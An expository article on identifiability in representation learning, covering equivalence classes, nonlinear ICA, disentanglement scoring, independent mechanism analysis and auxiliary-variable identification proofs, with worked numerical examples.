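# Identifiability and the reading of learned features as causal factors

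## Latent variables and what it means to identify them

A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its unknown quantities give the same distribution of observable data, so unlimited data would be enough to work out those quantities. Statisticians encountered non-identifiable models decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, and the same problem arises with neural networks. A network trained on images or text turns each input into a list of numbers. Researchers would like to interpret some of these numbers as properties of the world, such as the size of an object or the sentiment of a sentence, and sometimes as causes. They first need to know whether the data and the model's assumptions determine what the numbers are.

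The usual starting point is the model x = f(z), where x is an observation, such as the pixels of a photograph. The vector z holds the latent variables, unobserved quantities that are assumed to have generated x. The mixing function f, also unknown, maps z to x. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give an example from genomics, where x lists the expression levels of many genes and each entry of z stands for a biological process that changes the expression of a group of genes together. Some versions add noise to f(z). Most of the theory assumes that f is invertible, so each observation comes from exactly one z.

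A trained model works in the opposite direction, computing from x a vector ẑ, called its representation. A feature is one coordinate, direction or subspace of ẑ, whether or not it means anything to people. Ideally ẑ would equal z, but identifiability theorems guarantee only that ẑ = h(z) for some function h in a known set. What we can conclude about z from ẑ depends almost entirely on how large that set is.

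### The definition

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if any two parameter values θ and θ′ that give the same distribution of x must be equal. They illustrate how this can fail with a coin. The model of a real coin has a single parameter, which is fixed by the long-run frequency of heads. Suppose the coin is replaced by a program that draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The frequency of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = σ = 1 gives the same frequency as μ = σ = 2. More tosses or a better algorithm can't determine μ and σ separately, because the problem is in the model rather than the estimation method.

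All pairs (μ, σ) with the same ratio form an equivalence class, a set of solutions that are indistinguishable given the data and assumptions. The program is identifiable up to that class, so the data and assumptions determine its ratio but not its mean. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) turns this into a general test, in which a property of a representation is identifiable exactly when it is constant on the equivalence class. The test also applies to claims about single coordinates.

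### Nearness, brightness and a rotation

Let z1 be the nearness and z2 the brightness of a photographed object, each measured so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. Suppose that the two are independent and Gaussian. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2,  w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2.

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So w1 and w2 are again independent standard Gaussians. The density also shows this, since it depends on z only through z1² + z2², which equals w1² + w2².

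The pixels do not change either. A second mixing function g, which undoes the rotation and then applies f, gives g(w) = f(z) for every photograph. An object one unit nearer and one unit brighter than average has z = (1, 1) and w = (1.41, 0). It is moderately above average on both variables in the first description, but well above average on one and average on the other in the second. Raising w1 by one unit raises nearness and brightness by 0.71 each. Both descriptions assign the same probability to every possible collection of photographs, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. Rotating by any other angle gives a further description that fits equally well.

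Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that an ambiguity of this kind remains exactly when two conditions hold. The transformation must take an allowed latent distribution to an allowed one, and the mixing function that compensates for it must also be allowed. The rotation meets both conditions if f may be any smooth invertible function. Doubling z1 fails the first because the model fixes the variance at 1. Extra assumptions can therefore rule out ambiguities by restricting the mixing function, the latent distribution, or both. Independence is one such assumption, but it is far too weak to identify the latent variables when the mixing is nonlinear.

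### Four equivalence classes

**Any invertible map.** If f and the distribution of z are unrestricted, we can write x = f(m⁻¹(m(z))) for any invertible m, as Moran and Aragam do, and call m(z) the latent variables. m(z) keeps all the information in z, but we can't say what any single coordinate represents, because it may depend on nearness, brightness or any combination of the two.

**Linear maps.** In this class, ẑ = Az + b with A invertible, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the true variables, up to a constant, with unknown weights. By the constancy test, the statement "some weighted sum of the coordinates equals nearness, up to a constant" is identifiable, but "the first coordinate is nearness" is not. Finding the weights requires photographs with known distances. The rotation belongs to a narrower, rigid version of this class that also preserves distances between points.

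Results showing identifiability up to a linear map cover widely used models, but their meaning depends on what is being compared. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that retraining gives the same representation, from structural identifiability, which means that the representation matches latent variables that generated the data. They restate an earlier theorem that establishes statistical identifiability for GPT-type language models. With infinite data, perfect optimisation and a rich enough model class, the last-layer representations of two runs differ only by a linear map. When they aligned two independently trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-160M, the average mismatch was 0.22 of the diameter of the representation space after the best reordering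 of coordinates, 0.15 after the best rigid map and 0.13 after the best linear map. Individual coordinates evidently do not carry over well from run to run. The remaining mismatch of 0.13 suggests that the theorem holds only approximately in real training.

**Blockwise maps.** Sometimes the assumptions separate groups of latent variables without separating the members of a group. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) considers pairs of images that share their content, such as the object shown, and differ in style, such as its colouring. It defines the content block as identified when the learned block is an invertible function of the true one, and so contains "all and only information" about it. Each coordinate of the learned block then depends only on content variables, but the definition does not determine which ones or how many. *A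 Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly refers to identifying modules instead of individual scalar variables.

*SplitJEPA* (2026) compares recorded runs of a cube-pushing task and puts what the runs share and what varies between them in separate blocks. Its theorem identifies each block only up to an unknown orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. If nearness and brightness were in the same block, the 45-degree ambiguity would remain.

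Neither the linear nor the blockwise class contains the other, since a linear map may mix variables across blocks and a blockwise map may combine variables nonlinearly within a block. Blockwise results come later here because they rule out a coordinate's dependence on variables outside its block. If a block contains only one variable, a blockwise result already gives the next class for that variable.

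When latent variables are identified up to elementwise maps, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, ẑj = hj(zπ(j)), where π is an unknown reordering. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) proves this kind of recovery for data with suitable dependence over time or space. If a coordinate corresponds to nearness and hj is continuous, sorting photographs by that coordinate orders them from near to far or from far to near. The units remain unknown, so a value twice as large need not mean twice as near. Someone also has to look at the photographs to work out that the coordinate represents nearness, because the theorem doesn't provide labels.

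How precisely the latent variables must be identified depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy count a task as identifiable if its output is the same for every solution in the class, so a weak guarantee is enough for some tasks. Searching for the photographs most similar to a given one, for example, requires only distances, which a rotation preserves. But increasing the brightness without moving the object requires a coordinate for brightness.

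### Disentanglement and how researchers score it

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate depends on exactly one true latent variable, which an elementwise result guarantees. Moran and Aragam point out that the older machine learning literature used the word for statistically independent factors of variation. In the example above, w1 and w2 are disentangled in this older sense but not in the first, because they are independent but still mix the true latent variables.

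To measure disentanglement one needs the true variables, and so most tests run on synthetic data. The common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation of every true variable with every learned coordinate, picks the one-to-one matching with the largest total of absolute correlations, and averages over the d matched pairs:

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σj |corr(zj, ẑπ(j))|.

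Recovery up to order, sign and scale has an MCC of 1. When the elementwise maps are curved, researchers use rank correlation instead. The 45-degree rotation scores 0.71, because each true variable correlates at 1/√2 in absolute value with each rotated coordinate. No rotation of two independent standard variables can score lower, so in this setting 0.71 means complete mixing, not 71 per cent recovery. A linear regression from w back to z would still explain all the variance (R² = 1), because R² measures recovery up to linear equivalence, while MCC measures it up to elementwise equivalence.

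Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial encoders with known properties and checked the scores they received. They prove that when the true variables correlate strongly, MCC approaches 1 even for an entangled linear encoder. For example, an encoder that rotates nearness and brightness by 30 degrees scores 0.87 if the two are uncorrelated and 0.96 if they correlate at 0.95. They also report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the number of coordinates is half the number of samples. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own approximation, √(2 log m / n) up to a constant, which comes to about 0.11 for m = 500 coordinates and n = 1,000 samples. Either way, the bias is clearly upward, and their advice to report a random encoder's score alongside the real one seems sound.

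*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) adapts the measure to language models. For each known concept, it picks the feature that correlates best with that concept on training data, then scores the pair on test data in which the concepts vary independently. A feature therefore can't score well on one concept merely by tracking another that was correlated with it in training. But the method drops the one-to-one matching, so it can pick the same feature for two concepts.

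### Structural causal models and interventions

Nothing so far has involved causes. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. In the photographs above, neither variable influences the other. Suppose the photographer now uses a flash, so that near objects catch more light. The equations might be z1 := ν1 and z2 := 0.6 z1 + 0.8 ν2, where ν1 and ν2 are independent standard Gaussians, and the causal graph has an arrow from nearness to brightness. The reversed model, z2 := ν2 and z1 := 0.6 z2 + 0.8 ν1, produces the same joint distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues use this symmetry to show that observation alone does not reveal the direction of effect between two linearly related Gaussian variables.

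An intervention changes how one variable is produced and leaves the other equations alone. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes, as when the photographer replaces the flash with a lamp mounted on each object, at a strength unrelated to distance. A soft intervention only changes the influence of the causes, as a weaker flash would by lowering 0.6 to 0.3. Fixing brightness at a high value would leave nearness unchanged under the first model but raise it under the reversed one, so interventions can distinguish models that observation cannot. In the settings relevant here, interventions act on latent variables. Changing one pixel of a cell image is rarely a meaningful experiment, as Moran and Aragam remark, but disabling a gene is, although the experimenter may not know which latent variable this has altered.

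### Five questions

Interpreting a feature as a causal factor requires answering each of the following questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. *Is the feature unique under the assumptions?* This is a matter for proof, and the proof has to name the equivalence class.
2. *Do the assumptions hold?* Often nobody can check. Nelson and colleagues mention a guarantee for contrastive learning (training on pairs of related inputs) whose condition on the latent space is impossible to validate without the true latent variables.
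3. *Is the variable causal?* Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, derive 30 existing identification results from a single framework and conclude that the assumptions which identify variables need not be causal, while learning the graph among them often does require causal assumptions.
4. *Does it match a concept people use?* A factor can be perfectly well defined and still mean nothing to anyone.
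5. *If it lies inside a trained network, does the network use it?* An observer may be able to read nearness off one layer although no later computation depends on it.

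## Why statistical independence alone does not determine the latent variables

The rotation of nearness and brightness relied on both variables being Gaussian, since a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Most other distributions lack this symmetry, and with linear mixing that is enough to make the latent variables unique. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this by searching for a linear unmixing whose outputs are statistically independent. Nonlinear ICA allows f to be any smooth invertible function, as photographs seem to require. Independence then no longer determines the latent variables, because any data can be described by infinitely many sets of independent coordinates.

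### Independent coordinates from any data

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published this negative result in 1999. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Georges Darmois gave in 1952, and they describe the 1999 version as a slight generalisation. With two observed variables, one keeps the first and replaces the second by its conditional distribution function given the first:

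y1 = x1,  y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

y2 is the rank of x2, on a scale from 0 to 1, among all observations with the same x1. An observation with a higher x2 than 90 per cent of its group gets 0.9. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so y2 is independent of x1. Together, x1 and y2 determine x2, so they keep all the information in the data.

This argument does not depend on where the data came from. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, extend it to any number of variables by ranking each variable given all the earlier ones. They point out that taking the variables in a different order gives a different solution, and that the outputs are independent even if the true latent variables were not.

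Suppose that nearness and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that two instruments record their sum and their difference, x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 − z2. If the sum is t, and t is at most 1, then z1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t, so the rank of x2 is z1/t. The construction therefore gives

y1 = z1 + z2,  y2 = z1/(z1 + z2).

(For sums above 1, the second formula becomes (1 − z2)/(2 − z1 − z2).) An object with z = (0.6, 0.2) has y = (0.8, 0.75). If its brightness alone rises to 0.4, y becomes (1, 0.6), so both coordinates change. The total and the share are independent and together fully determine the data, but neither is nearness or brightness. Linear ICA would have recovered the true variables here, because the mixing is linear and the variables are not Gaussian. The ambiguity appears only when we allow nonlinear unmixing.

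Assuming particular distributions for the latent variables doesn't make independence sufficient to determine them. We can pass each independent coordinate through a one-dimensional function that gives it any continuous distribution, and the coordinates remain independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that independence is too weak an assumption whatever the distributions, including non-Gaussian ones.

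### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

By the late 2010s, many researchers were training neural networks to produce disentangled representations without labels, mostly by encouraging the coordinates to be independent. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the negative result that applies directly to this work. If z has a density and at least two coordinates, all independent, then there are infinitely many invertible functions m such that m(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of m(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

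The proof constructs m explicitly. It passes each latent variable through its own distribution function, which makes it uniform, and then through the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, which makes it standard Gaussian. It then applies a rotation, or any other orthogonal matrix without zero entries, and undoes the first two steps. If the latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, the first step changes nothing, and the rest is easy to follow for the point (0.9, 0.5):

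1. The inverse Gaussian distribution function turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.5 into 0.
2. Rotating (1.28, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91).
3. The Gaussian distribution function turns each 0.91 into 0.82, so the new point is about (0.82, 0.82).

The point (0.9, 0.9), which has the same nearness but more brightness, maps to about (0.50, 0.97). Both new coordinates change, although only one true variable does. The new variables still fill the unit square as evenly as the old ones, so a plot of them would show nothing wrong.

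As with the rotated Gaussians, a second model with m(z) as its latent variables produces the same observations. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to m(z), so any representation learned from x alone is entangled with respect to at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues note that similar results already existed in nonlinear ICA, and that their contribution is to construct two sets of latent variables that are completely entangled with each other.

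The ambiguity can also come from rotating only part of the space. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a map, taken from the 1999 paper, that rotates each point in a disc inside the unit square about the disc's centre. The angle depends on the point's distance from the centre and shrinks smoothly to zero at the rim. The map preserves area, so a uniform distribution stays uniform, and points outside the disc don't move. Even someone who knew the true latent variables for every photograph outside the disc could not work out those inside it from independence. Applying such maps to several discs in turn produces a very large family of wrong solutions.

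### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well six methods of the time worked in practice. All were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network computes latent variables from an image and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them, while a penalty keeps the latent variables close to a fixed distribution, called the prior. The variants add or strengthen penalties that encourage the latent variables to be independent. The team trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven collections of simple images, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true latent variables or a large number of labels.

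The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the other 41 per cent. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

Such variation would matter less if one could pick out the good runs afterwards. The researchers tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, but found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing a setting where labels were available and using it elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3 per cent with a different image collection, and to 54.9 per cent when the score changed too. Random choice would give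 roughly 50 per cent, so the advantage had nearly disappeared.

The penalties worked in a narrow sense, since latent variables sampled from the encoder generally became less correlated as the penalty increased. But the encoder's mean output, which researchers normally use as the representation, often became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer examples.

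These results are from 2019 and cover one family of methods on toy-like images, so they don't show what other methods would achieve. They also don't follow from the theorem, which shows that equivalent solutions exist but not which one a particular training run will reach. Some runs did score well. Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. This requires suitable assumptions about both the model and the data. Assumptions built into the model can single out one solution, but that solution is correct only if the process that generated the data also satisfies them.

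### Linear and sparse mixing

The oldest such assumption, made by linear ICA, is that each latent variable adds a fixed pattern to the observation in proportion to its value, as voices approximately do when several microphones record them in one room. If the latent variables are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable up to order, sign, scale and a constant shift. The Gaussian is special because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance remain independent when rotated. But rotating a uniform square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and at the far left or right corner the vertical coordinate can take only one value. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and a test of independence would reject them.

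Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the result still holds with additive Gaussian noise of any covariance if two conditions are met. The first is that the latent variables are "Gaussian-free", meaning that none of them is a sum of some variable and independent Gaussian noise. The second is that no column of the mixing matrix is a combination of the others. Buchholz and colleagues mention an earlier extension in which each observed variable passes through its own nonlinear function after the linear mixing. Neither extension applies to photographs of a moving object, because moving the object nearer changes which pixels it covers instead of adding a fixed pattern to them.

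Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, allow general nonlinear mixing but require each latent variable to affect only some of the observed ones. For every latent variable, there must be a set of observed variables that share only that latent variable. Suppose that gene 1 responds to processes A and B, gene 2 to B and C, and gene 3 to A and C. The condition holds because genes 1 and 3 share only A, genes 1 and 2 only B, and genes 2 and 3 only C. The theorem also requires the derivatives of f to vary enough from point to point, and the estimated mixing function to have no more connections than the true one, which in practice means searching for the sparsest model that fits. A wrong solution, such as a rotation, would generally need more connections. Under these conditions, the latent variables are identifiable up to elementwise maps.

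Sparsity helps even in the linear Gaussian case, which researchers had considered hopeless. If x1 = z1 and x2 = z2, the mixing matrix has two non-zero entries, but if the latent variables are rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix that produces the same data has four. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those above, preferring the sparser matrix removes this rotational ambiguity.

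Whether this assumption is plausible depends on the data. It seems reasonable for genes if each process regulates only a few of them. It fails for an object photographed at the centre of the frame, because every pixel that responds to the object's distance from the camera also responds to its brightness at some distances, so no set of pixels has only distance in common. The main nonlinear theorem also assumes as many observed variables as latent ones, but a photograph has far more pixels than factors. For that case, the paper gives a nonlinear result that removes only the ambiguity due to rotation.

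### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues restrict the geometry of the mixing instead. Let ∂f/∂zi be the direction in which the observation moves when zi increases slightly. Their approach, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), assumes that these directions are perpendicular to each other at every point. They motivate it with people talking in a room, whose positions nobody has fine-tuned to one another or to the microphones. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular. To measure violations they use the quantity

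c(z) = Σi log ‖∂f/∂zi‖ − log |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix with these directions as its columns. With two latent variables, the determinant is the area of the parallelogram that the two directions span. The area equals the product of their lengths only when they are perpendicular, so c is zero in that case and positive otherwise.

The sum-and-difference example shows how this can exclude a wrong solution. In the true model, raising z1 moves x in the direction (1, 1) and raising z2 moves it in the perpendicular direction (1, −1). In the Darmois solution with y = (0.8, 0.75), the corresponding directions are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.6), which are not perpendicular. Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has positive c on average if the observed variables depend on each other. They also exclude the map-to-Gaussian-and-rotate construction, except for special rotations, but only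 if f is conformal, meaning that it preserves all angles locally.

Ruling out known counterexamples does not prove uniqueness. Buchholz and colleagues prove full identifiability for conformal functions, under mild conditions on the densities, up to order, signs, a shift and one common scale factor. In three or more dimensions, a finite list of parameters describes all conformal maps of a space to itself. The class of IMA functions is far larger, and for it they prove only that the true f cannot be smoothly deformed within the class without changing the distribution of x or the behaviour near the edge of the latent space. Wrong solutions that no such deformation can reach may still exist, and they construct some for data whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. They conjecture that for typical data the latent variables are identifiable up to elementwise maps. If f only has to preserve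 volume, they prove that uniqueness fails even when the distribution of z is known.

In simulations, Gresele and colleagues trained 50 models at each of several weights for a penalty on c. Most models fitted the data well with or without the penalty, but those trained with it recovered the true latent variables better, as expected if likelihood alone can't distinguish between the candidates.

This research may also explain why VAEs sometimes succeed. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) prove that when a VAE's decoder adds very little noise and its encoder is the best possible, the training objective approaches the log-likelihood of the data minus c. Standard training therefore favours perpendicular directions without an explicit term for them. In their experiments, VAEs recovered the true latent variables when the data satisfied the IMA assumption. The proof assumes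 that x and z have the same dimension, which is unusual for VAEs in practice.

Perpendicularity can fail in ordinary cases, such as an image of a bright disc on a black background, with pixel values proportional to the disc's brightness. Raising the brightness multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so the image, as a vector of pixel values, moves along its own direction. Bringing the disc nearer enlarges it and increases the sum of squared pixel values, so this change also has a positive component in that direction. The directions for brightness and nearness are therefore not perpendicular, which violates the assumption.

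### Kinks in the mixing or in the latent distribution

Two further results restrict both the mixing function and the latent distribution. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, as they would if observations fell into clusters, and that f is piecewise affine. Such a function consists of flat pieces joined at folds, and ReLU networks compute functions of this kind. Intuitively, a wrong solution would have to fold the latent space somewhere, and the density would not be smooth at the fold, as a mixture of Gaussians requires. In the strongest version, each latent variable has its own independent mixture, and the latent variables are determined up to reordering, scaling and shifts. The assumption about the distribution is mild, since a mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution,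 but the assumption about f is much stronger.

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, reverse the two roles. They require the mixing function and its inverse to be analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent Taylor series around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and cosines are analytic, but a function with folds is not. The latent variables must be independent and share a known density with at least one kink, a point where its slope jumps. The main example is the Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|z|), which has a sharp peak at zero, so the data must come from factors that cluster around one exact value.

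To see how the proof works, let h be the function from the true latent variables to the learned ones, and ρ the shared density. If both sets of variables follow this density, the change-of-variables formula gives

Σi log ρ(zi) − Σi log ρ(hi(z)) = log |det Jh(z)|,

where Jh is the matrix of derivatives of h. The right-hand side is analytic, so it has no kinks. For Laplace variables, the first sum has a kink wherever some zi is zero, and the second wherever some hi(z) is zero. All of these have to cancel, which forces each learned variable to be zero exactly where one particular true variable is zero. A comparison of Taylor series then shows that the learned variable equals the true one up to its sign. In general the latent variables are identifiable up to order, signs and a shift. The map-to-Gaussian-and-rotate construction is no counterexample here, because it involves the distribution function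 of the latent variables, which isn't analytic if the density has a kink.

Manring and Huang tested this on simulated data with normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks. With 25 Laplace variables and analytic networks, the MCC was 0.95 on one of their two mixing functions, compared with 0.42 for Gaussian variables. With five Laplace variables on the same type of mixing, changing the activation function from the analytic tanh to the non-analytic LeakyReLU reduced the MCC from 0.94 to 0.14. Some of that drop may have another cause, because a rotation of five independent variables with equal variance can't score below 1/√5, or about 0.45. The LeakyReLU networks therefore either scrambled the variables in a more complicated way or fitted the data badly.

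The theorem also covers kinked densities on a bounded interval, but the method failed there, as the researchers had predicted. In the 25-variable test, Laplace variables cut off at −2 and 2 gave an MCC of only 0.40. On a bounded region, analytic networks can approximate any smooth function arbitrarily closely, including those that serve as counterexamples. The wrong solutions are outside the permitted class, but some members of the class come so close to them that training can't separate the two. Manring and Huang see a related limitation in the piecewise affine result. A ReLU network can approximate almost any mixing function, but the guarantee applies only if the true function is itself piecewise affine. A close fit to the data therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies, and the user has to know something about how the data arose.

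With real data, researchers usually have neither that knowledge nor the true latent variables to compare against. Manring and Huang trained ten models on the daily share returns of 15 companies from 1999 to 2026 and compared the learned variables between every pair of runs. The average MCC was 0.87 with a Laplace prior and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. The piecewise affine model with mixture priors reached 0.48, which they attribute to the data not meeting its assumptions. These figures concern what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. The Laplace prior made the runs agree, but this doesn't establish that the recovered variables generated the share prices.

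## What conditional independence given an observed variable proves

The assumptions in the last section restrict the mixing function, usually together with the distribution of the latent variables. Another approach leaves the mixing function almost free and uses a second observed quantity u, the auxiliary variable, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. For photographs, u could be the session in which the photographer took each picture. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the latent variables are independent of each other once u is known:

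log p(z|u) = q1(z1, u) + … + qn(zn, u).

Here qi(zi, u) is the log density of the i-th latent variable for a given value of u. Summing these log densities corresponds to multiplying the densities, so nearness and brightness are independent within any one session. The assumption still allows them to be dependent across sessions. For example, if outdoor sessions have distant, bright objects and studio sessions have near, dim ones, nearness and brightness correlate negatively in the pooled photographs.

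Many quantities can serve as u. In a time series, u can be the time, the segment of the recording or the previous observation. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner suggest a class label or an accompanying sound or text for images, and they suggest the stimulus the person received for brain scans. The later review by Hyvärinen and colleagues adds the index of a patient in a medical study or of a country in an international study.

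The negative results still apply within a single session, but the same unmixing function now has to give independent coordinates in every session. According to the review, this basically multiplies the number of independence constraints by the number of segments (here, sessions).

### Which changes rule out a rotation

Suppose that nearness and brightness are independent standard Gaussians in the first session, so the 45-degree rotation w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2, w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2 gives another independent pair. In the second session, the photographer moves around more. The variance of nearness rises to 4 and that of brightness stays at 1. Then

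cov(w1, w2) = (var z2 − var z1)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

The rotated coordinates now each have variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. They are independent in the first session but not in the second, which rules them out. The same happens at every angle except multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the variables or flip their signs.

A change between sessions does not rule out the rotation if it raises both variances equally or only shifts the means. If both variances rise to 4, the covariance of the rotated coordinates is (4 − 4)/2 = 0. If the second session instead raises the mean of nearness by 2 and leaves the variances at 1, the rotated coordinates have means of 1.41 and −1.41, but their variances are still 1 and their covariance is still 0. Adding a hundred more sessions that differ only in their means would not rule out the rotation either, because shifting the means does not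 change the variances or the covariance.

A third failure can occur with three latent variables. Suppose the camera's tilt is another standard Gaussian and the sessions change only the variance of nearness. Nearness can then no longer be rotated into the others, but brightness and tilt can still be rotated into each other. So u has to affect the latent variables in sufficiently different ways.

### The variability condition

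Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner make this requirement precise for all smooth invertible mixing functions. For each latent variable, take the slope and the curvature of its log density, ∂qi/∂zi and ∂²qi/∂zi². With n latent variables this gives a vector w(z, u) of 2n numbers. The variability condition requires that at every point z there are 2n + 1 values of u, from u0 to u2n, such that the 2n differences

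w(z, u1) − w(z, u0), …, w(z, u2n) − w(z, u0)

are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Nearness and brightness therefore need at least five sessions. If the condition holds and the log densities are smooth, the latent variables are identifiable up to elementwise invertible maps. The researchers say that this is the only one of their statistical assumptions that one can't regard as weak or natural.

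The proof explains why the number is 2n + 1. Suppose that some learned variables y are also independent given u, and let v be the function that turns them into the true ones, z = v(y). Now differentiate the log density of y with respect to two different learned variables, yj and yk. The result must be zero, because each term of that log density contains only one learned variable. Written in terms of the true variables, this gives

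Σi [qi″ (∂vi/∂yj)(∂vi/∂yk) + qi′ ∂²vi/∂yj∂yk] = a term without u,

where qi′ and qi″ are the slope and curvature. Subtracting the equation for u0 removes the right-hand side. For each pair j, k there are 2n unknowns left, namely one product of first derivatives and one second derivative for each true variable. The other values of u supply 2n equations with linearly independent coefficients, so every unknown is zero. Since the products of first derivatives are zero, no true variable can depend on two learned variables at the same point. It also can't depend on one of them here and another elsewhere, since v would have to stop being invertible at the point where they switch.

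The theorem comes with a training method called generalized contrastive learning. A neural network receives pairs (x, u), half of them real and half with the values of u shuffled, and learns to classify them as real or shuffled. Its output must have the form Σi ψi(hi(x), u), so each feature hi(x) interacts with u separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this output converges to the difference between the log densities of real and shuffled pairs. If the features together form an invertible function of x, each one equals a different latent variable up to an elementwise map.

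### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, build the same assumption into a VAE. An ordinary VAE uses one prior for all observations, whereas the prior of their identifiable VAE (iVAE) depends on u. Their theory also allows additive noise and more observed variables than latent ones, but it requires each latent variable to follow an exponential family:

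p(zi|u) = Qi(zi)/Zi(u) × exp(Σj λij(u) Tij(zi)), with j from 1 to k.

The functions Tij, called sufficient statistics, stay the same for all values of u, and only their weights λij(u) change. Zi(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² has k = 1, T(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²). If its mean changes with u too, k = 2 and the statistics are z and z².

Khemakhem and colleagues regard this restriction as mild because exponential families can approximate any distribution. But approximating a complicated distribution may require a large k, and the theorem requires nk + 1 suitable values of u. With five latent variables and ten statistics for each, it requires 51 values.

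To prove identifiability, suppose that a second model gives the same distribution of x for every u. The true model assigns latent variables z to an observation, and the second model assigns z̃. If the observations contain noise, both models add the same noise, so we can divide out its effect after a Fourier transform, and the noise-free distributions must also agree. The rest of the proof has four steps, shown here for k = 1.

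**Equate the densities.** For every x and u,

log |det J(x)| + Σi [log Qi(zi) − log Zi(u) + λi(u) Ti(zi)]

equals the same expression for the second model. J is the matrix of derivatives of the unmixing function. Its determinant measures how much that function stretches or squeezes the space around x, which is unknown.

**Subtract a reference value.** The terms with J and Qi do not depend on u, so subtracting the equation for a reference value u0 removes them:

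Σi [λi(u) − λi(u0)] Ti(zi) = Σi [λ̃i(u) − λ̃i(u0)] T̃i(z̃i) + a constant that depends on u.

Apart from constants, each side now measures how much more likely one photograph is in session u than in session u0. The stretching is the same in both sessions, so it cancels, which is why the mixing function can be almost arbitrary.

**Solve the linear system.** Each further value of u gives one more equation of this kind. Suppose that three sessions have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) for nearness and brightness, and that both models use Gaussians with mean zero. The weights of the true model are (−0.5, −0.5), (−0.125, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.125). Subtracting the first pair from the others leaves (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375), so the equations are

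0.375 z1² = a weighted sum of z̃1² and z̃2², plus a constant,
0.375 z2² = another such sum, plus a constant.

Dividing by 0.375 gives z1² = a z̃1² + b z̃2² + c. In general, if the matrix of weight differences is invertible, then T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c for some invertible matrix A. If both variances always changed by the same factor, the left-hand sides would all be multiples of z1² + z2², and we could not solve for z1² alone.

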